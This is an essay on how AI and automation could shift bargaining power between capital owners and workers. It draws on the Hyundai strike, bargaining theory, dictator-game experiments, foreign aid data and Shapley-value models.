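Hyundai plans to start using the Atlas robot in 2028 at its plant in the US state of Georgia, first to sort parts and from about 2030 to try assembling them. It had set no date for Korea, so the robot could not keep the Korean factories running during a strike. The Georgia plant itself might help the company more. Hyundai wants it to produce 500,000 vehicles a year by 2028, and because the union does not cover the plant, its sales would continue during a stoppage in Korea.

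In July the workers ended each shift two hours early for three days. In August they held their first full-day strike in ten years. The stoppages cut production by about 55,200 vehicles and cost more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, according to industry estimates in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). That is roughly $40,000 per union member. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) gave a much lower estimate of just over 1 trillion won. Neither figure measures lost profit, since a factory that makes fewer cars also buys fewer parts.

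Hyundai improved its July offer of a bonus of 350% of monthly pay plus 10 million won and some shares. The final deal included a bonus of 400% plus 12.7 million won, and 61.5% of voting members approved it, Money Today reported in *Performance bonus of 400% plus 12.7 million won* (2026). CBT News, in *Hyundai, union reach tentative deal after strike*, also reported a 4.1% rise in base pay, 500 new technical jobs in 2027 and 2028, and provisions on job security as AI spreads.

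Hyundai agreed to share information about new technology projects, and both sides agreed to respond jointly to changes in the industry. They also said that AI and robotics were essential to the company's survival. The strike clearly won workers more money, but it is harder to tell how much control it gave them over robots. A right to information is much weaker than the veto the union demanded in January.

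In all three disputes, the employers had no machine that could do most of the strikers' work when the strike began. AI might have been a promising outside option, but it added little to the employers' income during the strike. These victories are therefore weak evidence of what a union could win against an employer whose AI kept working through a strike.

### Is technology to blame?

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that employers' power, rather than technology, has kept pay down. In its view, this happened because unions declined and employers gained more control over wages, so the remedy is to rebuild workers' bargaining power.

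*Automation and occupational wage trends*, published by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, found that union bargaining coverage matters more for wage growth in highly routine jobs than in other jobs, and that routine jobs lose coverage faster when national coverage declines. In the US, pay in highly routine jobs fell behind pay in low-wage occupations through 2015, but it might have kept up if coverage had stayed at its 1984 level.

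But the same study found that higher relative pay in automatable jobs may increasingly mean fewer people employed in them, a trade-off that Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory predicts. Byambasuren's results also make it hard to separate the two explanations, because the effect of robots on employers' power depended on how strong the unions were. Technology gave employers an alternative to workers, which they could use to hold down pay where unions were weak.

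Even if automation reduces labor's share of income, it doesn't have to reduce wages. An hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labor share. If output is $100 an hour and the share is 60%, the wage is $60. If automation raises output to $125 and lowers the share to 52%, the wage rises to $65.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, proved that in a competitive economy where doubling both labor and capital doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimated that the actual share was above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied. For the United States, they estimated that a 1% fall in the labor share, such as from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by about 2.4%, and that the falling share accounted for 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

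These estimates are fragile because they depend on the unit used to measure capital. A large part of the formula multiplies the labor share by the logarithm of capital per hour worked, and changing the unit changes that logarithm. In the simplest version of the formula, with a labor share of 60% and $180 of capital per hour, a 1% fall in the share raises wages by about 2.1%. If the same capital is counted as 0.18 thousand dollars, wages fall by about 2% instead. This happens because the calculation holds general productivity constant while automation changes, and what it means to hold productivity constant depends on the unit. The problem affects the claim that wages would rise in all twelve countries as the labor share falls, but not the theoretical point that they can.

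Autor and Kausik's result assumes competition. If labor's share of income falls because firms use market power or extract rents from their workers, they expect wages to fall too. They add that even if the average wage rises, people in some industries could be worse off, and most of the extra income from capital would go to the few people who own a lot of it.

When pay is set by bargaining, it also depends on whether the employer can use AI to keep earning during a strike. For example, suppose AI raises what the employer and worker produce together from 100 to 200, and lets the employer earn 120 without the worker. If the employer can earn that 120 only by ending negotiations and replacing the worker, the employer gets 120 and the worker gets 80, which is more than the old wage of 50 but a smaller share of the total. If the employer can also earn 120 during a strike, reaching a deal adds only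 80, and the worker gets half of that. Pay then falls from 50 to 40, even though output has doubled.

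## When does AI wealth stop being a joint gain?

AI could make a country far richer without giving its people more bargaining power. New wealth is a joint gain only if its owners need the people to produce it.

The owner and the people in the example together produced 100 a year, and the people got 45. Suppose AI raises output to 1,000, while the people could still make only 10 a year on their own. The table shows how the people's income depends on what the owner could make without them, assuming the owner keeps earning that amount during negotiations.

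| Owner's income without the people | Joint gain | People's income | People's share of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 970 | 495 | 49.5% |
| 500 | 490 | 255 | 25.5% |
| 900 | 90 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 920 | 70 | 45 | 4.5% |
| 980 | 10 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 990 | 0 | 10 | 1% |

If the owner can make 900 alone, the people get 55. That is 10 more than before AI, but their share of the total has dropped from 45% to 5.5%. Once the owner can make more than 920 alone, the people are worse off than before AI, even though the country is ten times as rich.

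The people's income is half of what they add to the owner's output plus half of what they could make on their own. If the owner could make 900 alone, the people add 100. They could make 10 on their own, so they get half of 110, or 55. The size of the total doesn't matter. If output were 10,000 and the owner could make 9,900 alone, the people would still get 55.

At 990, the people add 10 by working for the owner, which is what they could make in their gardens. A deal therefore produces no joint gain, and the owner loses nothing if they refuse to work. More patience or skill won't help them, because any share of zero is zero. Unless they can threaten some harm, anything they get above 10 depends on what the owner chooses to give. The owner is then giving rather than bargaining, and the evidence on how much people give in that position comes from a different kind of experiment.

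At this point, a disagreement payoff and an outside option also lead to the same split. If the owner's 900 were an outside option, available only by ending the talks for good, the people would get 100 instead of 55. If the owner could earn 990 instead, the people would get 10 in either case.

### How safe is the people's 10?

When there is no joint gain, people live entirely on their disagreement payoff, which is what they can get without a deal with the AI's owner. They might grow their own food, but gardens need land and water, and someone has to protect the crops from theft. The owner may control the land, the water and the protection.

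Suppose some people earn 10 a year from the land they live on, and a data center could earn 12 there. If they own the land and the courts protect their title, they can rent it out for between 10 and 12 and end up better off. If they are tenants, the landlord can replace them with the data center, and they lose their 10. The same growth in AI can therefore help people who own their land and ruin those who rent it.

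An owner might also profit from making the people poorer. If the owner can make 990 alone and finds a way to cut the gardens' yield from 10 to 4, working for the owner becomes worthwhile for them again. The joint gain is now 6, so the people get 7 and the owner gets 993.

### More possible deals, less for the people

Under Nash's rule, the people can lose even if AI only makes new deals possible and doesn't change the threat point. Suppose that the owner and the people can each gain up to 100 units of satisfaction. They can give 100 to one side and nothing to the other, or choose a compromise in which each gains 75. Nash's rule selects the compromise. AI then makes possible a deal in which the owner gains 100 and the people gain 70. The product of the gains rises from 5,625 to 7,000, so Nash's rule selects the new deal. The people lose 5, although all the old deals are still available. Kalai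 and Smorodinsky designed their alternative rule to avoid this. It would give each side about 77, using a lottery between the new deal and the one that gives the people 100.

This can happen when one side can't easily hand over part of its gain, as with status or control. The table above excludes such cases because the parties can pay each other in money, so each side's half grows whenever the joint gain does.

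### The race between automation and machines

How much people add depends on how quickly engineers automate tasks and how quickly owners build the machines to do them. Suppose each product requires ten one-hour tasks and people can work 100 hours in total. People can do any task, but machines can do only the automated ones.

| Tasks that machines can do | Machine hours available | Products made | Products added by one more hour of human work |
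|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 200 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 9 of 10 | 200 | 30 | 0.1 |
| 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 1,000 | 110 | 0.1 |
| 10 of 10 | 10,000 | 1,010 | 0.1 |

In the first row, half the tasks require people, so people's time limits production and some machines sit unused. In the second row, engineers have automated four more tasks, but nobody has built more machines. Machine time is now scarce, and people spend most of their hours on tasks that a machine could do. If employers compete for workers and pay them what an extra hour of work adds to output, wages fall by half even though output rises.

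In the third row, the owners have built enough machines to do all nine automated tasks. People do only the tenth, which is the bottleneck, and their wage is ten times as high as in the second row.

People's time remains the scarce input only if the number of machine hours per human hour exceeds the number of automated tasks per remaining task. That threshold is 9 when nine tasks in ten are automated and 99 when 99 in 100 are. So wages can keep rising through the last stretch of automation only with an enormous number of machines, and once machines can do every task, no number is enough. Real production is more flexible than this calculation assumes, so wages would change less abruptly.

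### When machines can do everything

In the last two rows of the table, machines can do all ten tasks and people still earn 0.1 products an hour. But as the machines multiply, the people's share of output falls from 9% to 1%.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) proves a general version of this result. The paper assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work, and that computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing. People who work then save computing power that their employer can use for something else. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $30 of goods, no employer will pay the nurse more than $30 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Wages therefore stay above zero, but labor's share of income tends to zero.

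Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Energy production and scientific research are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, the arts and academic economics may be supplementary. AI eventually takes over at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because human labor alone could not keep up with the rest of the economy. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but it pays less than the computing cost of replacing people, because employers would otherwise automate it.

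A rough calculation shows how far the share could fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. By that measure, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match eight billion people. But Restrepo also cites a long-run limit of 10⁵⁴ operations a second, at which people would contribute less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total. AI may also need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job, so machines could overtake people sooner.

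Workers in Restrepo's model do better than people who face a single owner, because many employers compete for them. If an owner's machines could produce 900 alone and people raised the total to 1,000, competing employers would pay the people the full 100 they add, while a single owner would pay them 55. If the machines' output grew to 9,000 and the people still added 100, neither payment would change.

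### Can people live on what they add?

A positive wage may still be too low to live on. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher after full automation than before, but this depends on the computing power needed for each kind of work settling at some level above zero. If AI kept needing less computing power to do the same job, the ceiling on wages would keep falling.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call labor economically redundant when machines can do every job for less than it costs to keep a person alive. Suppose a machine that can replace a worker in the most difficult job costs $1 billion, keeping that worker alive costs $1,000, and the machine's cost halves every two years. After about 20 halvings, or 40 years, the machine costs less than keeping the worker alive.

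Cheaper goods would not necessarily solve this problem. AI might lower the price of food as well as wages, but wages could fall faster if machines became better than people at turning energy and raw materials into useful work. Trade theory doesn't rule this out. It shows that a country can gain from trade even if it is worse than its partners at producing everything, but it assumes that the country's workers will be there whether or not they earn enough to survive.

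Wages could also fall below subsistence even if some jobs still required a person. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which a worker has to switch on the machines every morning. Human labor is still essential there, but one person is enough, and competition for the job could drive the pay down to almost nothing.

After full automation, most income would go to the owners of the equipment that AI runs on. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect computers and robots to then become the slowest-growing essential input, and their share of income to approach 100%. Everyone has one brain to work with, but ownership of capital is very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means complete equality and 1 means one person has everything, they cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9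 for publicly traded shares. They conclude that only policies that change who owns this capital, or who receives its income, could then reduce inequality effectively.

### Things people want from people

Some customers want a human performer even if a robot could play the music equally well. If the owner does too, the 990 from producing alone doesn't include everything the owner wants, so the owner still has a reason to make a deal.

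Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a weak preference of this kind could keep labor's share of income high. In its example, machine-made goods can give a person up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services can add at most 1 more. Each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. If the supply of human services is fixed at one unit per person, labor's share of spending rises from 9% with one unit of machine-made goods per person to 52% with five and 99% with ten. By then, another machine-made good is worth almost nothing to people, so they spend nearly all their money on human services such as concerts.

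Forethought nevertheless concludes that labor's share will probably approach zero, for several reasons:

- Other things are scarce too, including natural beaches, minerals and patented products. Mining makes up 1.2% of US output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%.
- In some contests, such as wars and lawsuits, each side wants more than its rival has, so it may never have enough machines.
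- Human services take time. Someone who could spend the evening on much better machine-made entertainment might not go to the concert even if it were free.
- Inventors keep creating new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and spend the rest of their income on songs. Instead they got cars and smartphones.

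Some evidence supports the last argument. Forethought cites research by the economist Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labor to produce. Yet labor's share of income has fallen as the country has grown richer, because new technology created more uses for capital. Nobody has seen an economy in which machines could do everything, so past spending may not be a good guide to how much people would then pay for a human to do the work.

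Even a high labor share might do little for most people if the money went to a few star performers. Korinek and Juelfs add that such jobs, which they call *nostalgic*, survive only if customers can tell humans from machines, still prefer humans when the machines do better work, and have enough income to pay them. The last condition matters most to people who own nothing. They can sing for each other, but they need to offer something the owner wants to buy to get a share of the owner's wealth.

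### Do owners need customers?

Korinek and Juelfs call it a fallacy that owners would have to keep people prosperous in order to have customers. Someone has to want what the machines produce, but it could be the owners themselves, who might use all of it to build more machines. People who buy things could also pay for them with income from property or government benefits instead of wages.

Suppose an owner who can make goods worth 990 alone gives the people 200 to buy some of them. The owner gets all the money back but has given up goods worth 200. An owner who could use the goods they bought would have been better off without the customers.

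Customers matter more to a firm that makes only one kind of product and can't use it all itself. But even when a whole industry depends on workers' spending, each firm may still replace its own workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain this with a model of competing firms. For example, suppose an industry has seven equal firms:

1. A worker earns 100, and AI can do the same job for 80. Replacing the worker saves the firm 20.
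2. The worker recovers 30 of the lost 100 from other work or benefits, and used to spend half of any income on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses 35 in sales.
3. The firm that replaced the worker bears only a seventh of that loss, or 5. It comes out 15 ahead, and its six rivals lose 5 each.
4. If all seven firms do this, each saves 20 per job and loses 35 in sales.

All the firms would make more money if none of them automated. But each firm gains 15 by replacing a worker whatever the others do, so an agreement not to automate would not last unless someone could enforce it. A basic income would raise every firm's sales but would not remove the reason to automate, because a firm would still lose only 5 in sales by replacing a worker.

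A single firm that controlled the whole industry would bear the full loss of 35, so it would start replacing its workers only once AI cost less than 65. Workers' spending therefore gives them little protection against competing firms, and none against united owners once AI is cheap enough. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also first assume that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. When they relax this assumption, the firms have less reason to regret automating.

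### Which owners would want a basic income?

Owners who sell different things may disagree about whether to support their customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models a country in which the owners hold all the political power and AI has replaced skilled workers. People buy goods in order of need, and each good has one owner who can mass-produce it.

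Suppose that each person earns 10 from unskilled work, and that every good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make. People can afford the first ten goods on the list. The owner who makes the eighth good already sells to everyone, so has no reason to support a basic income, while the owner who makes the twelfth sells nothing. A tax of one third on profits would fund a basic income of 2 for everyone, just enough for them to buy the twelfth good as well. Its owner would then earn 0.33 per person after tax instead of nothing, but the profit of each of the first ten owners would fall from 0.50 to 0.33 per person.

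If one owner could set policy alone, people's income would depend on what that owner sold. The maker of the eighth good would choose no tax, and the maker of the twelfth would choose a tax of one third.

The result changes if the owners compete to pay politicians for the policies they want. In Saint-Paul's model, the policy that gives the owners the highest total profit wins. In the example, total profit per person is 5 without the tax and 4 with it. The owners pay 2 in tax and get the money back as sales, but they spend 1 making the extra goods. The makers of basic goods can therefore outbid the makers of luxuries, and people get no basic income.

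Owners in this model could also block AI so that skilled workers keep their jobs and continue buying luxuries. When owners compete for influence, they block AI only if they expect high taxes on their profits once it arrives.

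## What do people get who have nothing to bargain with?

Once the owner can make 990 alone, there is no joint gain to divide, and anything the people get beyond their own 10 is a gift. Economists study such gifts with the *dictator game*, an experiment in which one person divides a sum of money and the other can't refuse, haggle or retaliate, so a dictator who cared only about money would keep everything.

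In dictator games, one player alone decides how to split a sum of money with another, and most of these dictators give some away. Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred experiments in *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011). On average, dictators gave away 28% of the money. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money evenly and 5% gave it all away.

If an AI owner gave like the average dictator in the experiments, the people would receive 28% of the owner's 990, or 277, on top of their own 10. When the owner could make only 900 alone and had to bargain for the rest, the people got 55. It is hard to believe that people would do better with no leverage than with a little, as these figures imply, and later experiments give good reasons to doubt that AI owners would give 28%.

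### Whose money is it?

In most dictator games, the researcher gives the dictator money and immediately asks whether they want to share it. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom had dictators earn the money first by answering exam questions. When the dictators were also completely anonymous, about 95% gave nothing. Anonymity alone can't explain this, because in an earlier experiment with equally anonymous dictators and unearned money, about 40% shared.

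Oxoby and Spraggon (2004), in *Yours, Mine, and Ours*, varied who earned the money. One student in each pair earned $10, $20 or $40, depending on their score on a 20-question exam. When the dictators took the exam, every one of them kept all the money. When the recipients took it, dictators were far more generous than usual. If the recipient had earned $40, no dictator kept everything and 63% gave back more than half. But if the recipient had earned only $10, which was possible by guessing, 38% of dictators gave nothing.

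People who built or financed an AI company will probably think they earned their wealth, so the experiments with earned money are a better guide to their behavior than the 28%. Their heirs might feel differently. Owners might also share more if they saw the wealth as partly the work of others, which it arguably is, since AI systems learn from text that millions of people wrote. However, Oxoby and Spraggon's dictators knew that one particular person had earned the money and roughly how well that person had done, while an AI owner can't easily see what any one writer contributed.

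### When the dictator can also take

In a standard dictator game, the dictator can give money or keep it, but someone with real power over others can also take what they have. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) let some dictators take money from the recipient. Each student started with $5, and each dictator had another $5 to share. In a final version, the students first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour, which paid dictators $10 and recipients $5.

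| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave something | Recipient's average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | +$1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | +$0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 6% | −$1.00 |

If dictators gave because they disliked inequality, an extra option they didn't want to use should not have affected their giving. List suggests they were looking for clues about how to behave. In the standard game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice, but once taking is possible, a dictator can give nothing and still feel fairly decent.

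Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar effect in a game where dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect of the option to take. When Zhang and Ortmann (2014) repeated the analysis in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, Engel's other important results held up, but the option turned out to have a substantial effect.

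The version with earned money most resembles the position of an AI owner who also controls the land, the water and the police. Two thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took, so respect for what others had earned protected recipients better than generosity did. But 13 of the 47 dictators took money, about $53 in all, and three gave about $6 in all.

Each recipient in the experiment faced only one dictator, while a population might face several powerful owners. If each of five owners were as likely to take as these students were, there would be an 80% chance that at least one would. The people would then keep their 10 only if the other owners, or a government, stopped whoever tried to take it.

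### Giving to someone in view

People give more when they can see who will receive the money. Buchanan, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*, gave shoppers in a Californian mall $20 and asked how much of it to take to a stranger standing about 40 feet away. The shoppers gave 61% on average. Those who decided in front of a video camera gave 41%, and those whose friends could also watch on a screen gave 59%. In comparable laboratory games, the people dividing the money gave 26%.

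These shoppers were probably friendlier than most, since only 18% of the people the researchers approached agreed to take part. They were also dividing money they had not earned. Still, the result suggests that generosity depends partly on contact, and an AI owner could live without ever meeting the people who need help.

### Foreign aid

Foreign aid offers evidence about much larger sums. Rich countries send money to people abroad who can't vote in the donors' elections, strike in their factories or fight in their armies. In 2025 the main donor countries gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their combined national income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). That is less than a hundredth of the share that the average player gives away in the dictator game.

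Foreign aid fell 23.1% in 2025 after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, the largest drop on record. In 2024, aid had been 0.34% of donors' income, the OECD (2026) reported. The United States cut its aid by 57%, which accounted for three quarters of the drop, but 26 of the 34 donors gave less than in 2024. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) projects a further fall of 6.9% in 2026, from 0.25% of income to 0.23%. These two percentages use a measure that counts loans differently from the one behind the 2024 figure.

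Donors don't necessarily give more when they become richer. They cut aid even though their economies grew by 1.7% in 2025. In 2020, when the pandemic shrank their economies by about 4%, they increased aid by 4%. The OECD calculates that if they had kept giving the same share of income, aid would have risen by 1.4% in 2026. It attributes the cuts to policy choices, made under pressure to reduce deficits and to spend more on defense and on priorities at home.

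Some of this aid also serves the donors' own interests, so 0.26% probably overstates what these governments give out of generosity:

- Donors spent 13.2% of the money on refugees inside their own borders.
- Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the donors and the institutions of the European Union, partly as loans. All the world's least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Many donors see Ukraine's defense as important to their own security.
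- The only other time that aid fell for three years in a row was from 1992 to 1995, after the Cold War. This is what one would expect if some of the earlier aid had been meant to win allies against the Soviet Union.

Eurodad (2026), a network of campaign groups, accuses donors of increasingly using aid for strategic and commercial purposes.

In other ways, the comparison may be too pessimistic about AI owners. Official aid leaves out private charity, and some governments give much more than the average. Norway gives 1.03% of its income. Owners may also care more about people in their own country than taxpayers care about foreigners. Rich countries spend far more on their own poor than on poor people abroad, but that could be either because people care more about them or because they can vote. Aid is a closer guide to what people would get in countries that own little AI, since they would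 depend on the goodwill of owners abroad.

### Would a small fraction be enough?

Optimists can accept all this evidence and still expect people to do well. If AI makes its owners enormously rich, a tiny fraction of their income could support everyone else in comfort.

The donors' combined national income is about $67 trillion a year. Suppose AI owners start with the same income and divide a fixed share of it equally among the world's eight billion people. The last two columns show what each person would receive per year, in today's prices.

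| Owners' yearly income | If owners give 0.26% | If owners give 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $67 trillion | $22 | $84 |
| 10 times as much | $218 | $840 |
| 100 times as much | $2,200 | $8,400 |
| 1,000 times as much | $22,000 | $84,000 |

Once income has grown a thousandfold, owners only as generous as today's aid donors would give a family of four about $87,000 a year. Among equally rich owners, the total would be the same if one in a hundred gave away 26% of their income and the rest gave nothing.

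Generous owners might fall behind rivals who reinvest everything, but small gifts would put them only slightly behind. If two owners start with equal fortunes that double every year, and one gives away 1% of their fortune each year, that owner will be about 10% behind after ten years.

Timing is a more serious problem. The owners' income would take about ten years to grow a thousandfold if it doubled every year, and 234 years if it grew 3% a year. People who lost their wages when the owners' income had grown only tenfold would receive $218 a year, and many could starve before the larger sums arrived.

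The gift would also have to buy what people need. If owners outbid everyone else for land, someone with $22,000 a year could afford plenty of cheap gadgets but not a home.

The fraction that owners give away might also change as their wealth grows. It might rise, because another billion dollars matters little to someone who has trillions, or fall if owners were competing with each other for military power. In Oxoby and Spraggon's dictator game experiment, players gave away about the same share of unearned money whether they had $10 or $40, but that range is much too narrow to settle the question.

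### Why elites might stop sharing

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects advanced AI and humanoid robots to give elites reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a universal basic income. In this account, owners of capital have throughout history depended on workers and people with skills, and those people have depended on them. The new technology would end this mutual dependence, and a country's output, inventions and military strength would no longer depend on the size of its population.

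Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would be terrible if it happened. The lack of an incentive to share would not be enough to cause it, since nearly two thirds of dictators in the standard game give something despite having no material incentive to do so.

Goodwill would therefore have to weaken too, and Carvalho gives a reason it might. Elites could withdraw from everyone else into households served by machines, which would erode the empathy and shared national identity that help sustain democratic institutions. The mall experiment and the low level of foreign aid both fit the idea that people give less to those who are distant from them, though neither tests what happens when an elite withdraws from its own society.

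Carvalho says the closest precedent is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. Colonists could seize land as well as share what they had, so they were more like List's dictators who could take than like dictators in the standard game.

Carvalho also questions whether there would be vast wealth to share. In this scenario, replacing people with AI and robots could make the economy shrink dramatically. If owners' income did not grow, even a gift of 1% would come to only $84 per person a year.

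The blog post *The benevolence of the butcher* reaches a similar conclusion about incentives. Its title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. The post imagines about 10,000 people who own all the AI and robots, trade with each other and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. It argues that a basic income funded by taxing AI wealth would depend on these owners' benevolence.

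One commenter objected that states collect taxes by threatening force and that citizens of a democracy can vote for those taxes. The post's author replied that such institutions might last for a while out of inertia, but would not be stable once the powerful no longer needed anyone else.

The commenter also noted that the owners' position depends on institutions. Most of what they have is legal title, which has value only because courts and police enforce it. In a dictator game, the experimenter guarantees that the dictator's decision is final. AI owners have no such guarantee as long as a government that answers to voters can tax them. That would change if their machines became able to defend their property against that government.

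## Who can claim a share when there are many parties?

In the earlier examples, one owner bargained with a people who acted as a single group. Real owners deal with many separate workers, suppliers and towns, and some of them can make a deal that leaves the others out. A party's share then depends on how much the rest could produce without it.

Game theorists study bargaining among many parties as a *cooperative game*, in which any group can form and sign a binding agreement. They begin by listing what each group could produce by itself. For example, suppose an owner produces nothing alone, 60 with one worker and 100 with two, and the workers produce nothing without the owner. The owner is a *veto player*, a party without which no group can produce anything.

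### Two ways to divide 100

The *Shapley value* gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. For example, an owner and two workers can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Owner adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, A, B | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Owner, B, A | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| A, owner, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, owner, A | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| A, B, owner | 100 | 0 | 0 |
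| B, A, owner | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 53.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

Shapley proved in 1953 that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, which *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) lists. The parties share everything they produce, interchangeable parties get equal shares, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and a party's share in two games combined is the sum of its shares in each. Some people also treat the Shapley value as a measure of what each party deserves, but here it is only an estimate of bargaining power.

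The *core* is the set of divisions that no group can block by breaking away. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cooperative Games* explains that a group can block a division if it has an alternative that all its members prefer. In the example, neither worker can get more than 40. If A held out for 45, the owner and B would have 55 between them, but they could make 60 without A. Any wage from 0 to 40 is in the core, so the core limits pay but doesn't predict an exact wage.

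Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied these ideas to a landlord and landless peasants in *Ownership and the Production Function* (1967). *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) restates their model. The landlord's Shapley value is the average of the harvests the farm would yield with no peasants, one peasant, two peasants and so on up to the full number. If every peasant adds the same amount, the landlord gets half the crop.

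Shapley compares this with the wage under pure competition, which equals what a worker adds when everyone else is already at work. In the three-party example that wage is 40, well above the Shapley value of 23.3. The competitive wage can also be lower than the Shapley value. If the owner could produce 90 with one worker and 100 with two, each worker's Shapley value would be 18.3, although the second worker adds only 10. The owner and one worker would do better by leaving the other worker out. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* notes that the Shapley value doesn't always lie in the core.

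### Adding AI to the example

Now suppose AI lets the owner produce 90 alone, 96 with one worker and 100 with two. Each worker's Shapley value falls from 23.3 to 2.3, and the most a worker can get in the core falls from 40 to 4.

| Owner's output with 0, 1 and 2 workers | Owner's Shapley value | Each worker's Shapley value | Most a worker can get in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 60, 100 | 53.3 | 23.3 | 40 |
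| 90, 96, 100 | 95.3 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the workers are *null players*, parties that add nothing to what any group can produce. Both rules give them nothing, whether the total is 100 or 1,000.

Forming a union would not change this. If the two workers in the first row bargain as one, they and the owner need each other equally, so the union gets 50, or 25 per worker instead of 23.3. In the second row, the union and the owner split the 10 that the workers add, so each worker gets 2.5 instead of 2.3. In the other rows, the union has nothing to withhold.

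Owning part of the business makes a much larger difference. Shapley also considers a farm that many people own in small plots and work together. Each person's Shapley value is close to a weighted average of their shares of the land and the labor. The weight on land is the fraction of the crop that a single landlord would have received. In the example, that fraction is 53% before AI and 95% with partial automation.

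A person who supplies 1% of the labor and owns no land would therefore get about 0.47% of the output before AI and 0.05% afterwards. A person who supplies 1% of the labor and owns 1% of the land would get 1% in both cases. If "land" stands for the computers and robots that AI runs on, owning some of it can protect people whose work has lost its value, provided they already own it when the change comes.

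The Shapley value and the core, as used here, depend only on what groups can produce. Shapley points out that threats that would leave the party carrying them out worse off require a modified calculation, devised by the economist John Harsanyi. Null players, who add nothing to output, could therefore still have leverage by threatening harm, and they might still matter to a government that needs their votes.

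### What if owners compete?

Two owners who need the same worker are in a weak position. Suppose either could produce 100 with that worker and nothing alone. If one offers 70, the other would rather offer 80 than end up with nothing, and neither has a reason to stop until the offer reaches 100. The only division in the core gives the worker everything.

The Shapley value is less extreme, giving the worker 66.7 and each owner 16.7. Shapley finds the same proportions in a glove market where one person has a left glove, two people each have a right glove, and only complete pairs are worth anything. With one left glove and eight right gloves, the person with the left glove gets 89% of the value and each person with a right glove gets 1.4%.

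The crowded side can sometimes become the scarce side by holding back supply. With three right gloves and two left gloves, competition makes right gloves worthless. If two holders of right gloves withdraw, the third has the only right glove on the market and can demand nearly the whole value of a pair. Shapley observes that this wastes a pair of gloves, but the threat is credible and could raise the price of right gloves. Workers could use the same tactic, and so could owners who agreed not to outbid each other.

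Competition between owners also helps workers when there are as many workers as owners. Suppose there are two owners and two workers, and each owner can produce nothing alone, 60 with one worker and 100 with two. A worker who earned less than 40 could get a better offer from the other owner, because a second worker would add 40 to that owner's output. No owner would pay a worker more than 60, which is what a first worker adds. Each worker's pay in the core is therefore between 40 and 60, compared with between 0 and 40 when there is a single owner.

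With partial automation, competition between the two owners raises the range of possible pay from 0–4 to 4–6. With full automation, pay is zero however many owners there are, because no owner has a reason to bid.

Owners who need no workers may still compete for customers. Suppose competition cuts the price of a loaf of bread from 1 to 0.10. Someone with an income of 10 can then buy 100 loaves instead of 10, but someone with no income still can't buy any.

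People can improve someone else's bargain without getting anything themselves. In an example from Modica's lecture notes on game theory, the owner of a resource earns 1 alone, 2 with a weaker partner, and 3 with a stronger partner or with both. Suppose the owner is a firm, the weaker partner is a worker, and the stronger one is a company that sells AI. In the core, the worker gets nothing and the AI company gets at most 1, because the firm could earn up to 2 by hiring the worker instead. Without the worker, the AI company could demand up to 2.

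The worker's presence can therefore save the firm as much as 1 unit. Under the Shapley value, the worker receives a sixth of a unit for this, but in the core the firm keeps the whole saving. So workers who are still willing and able to do a job may keep AI cheap for their former employers without being able to charge for doing so.
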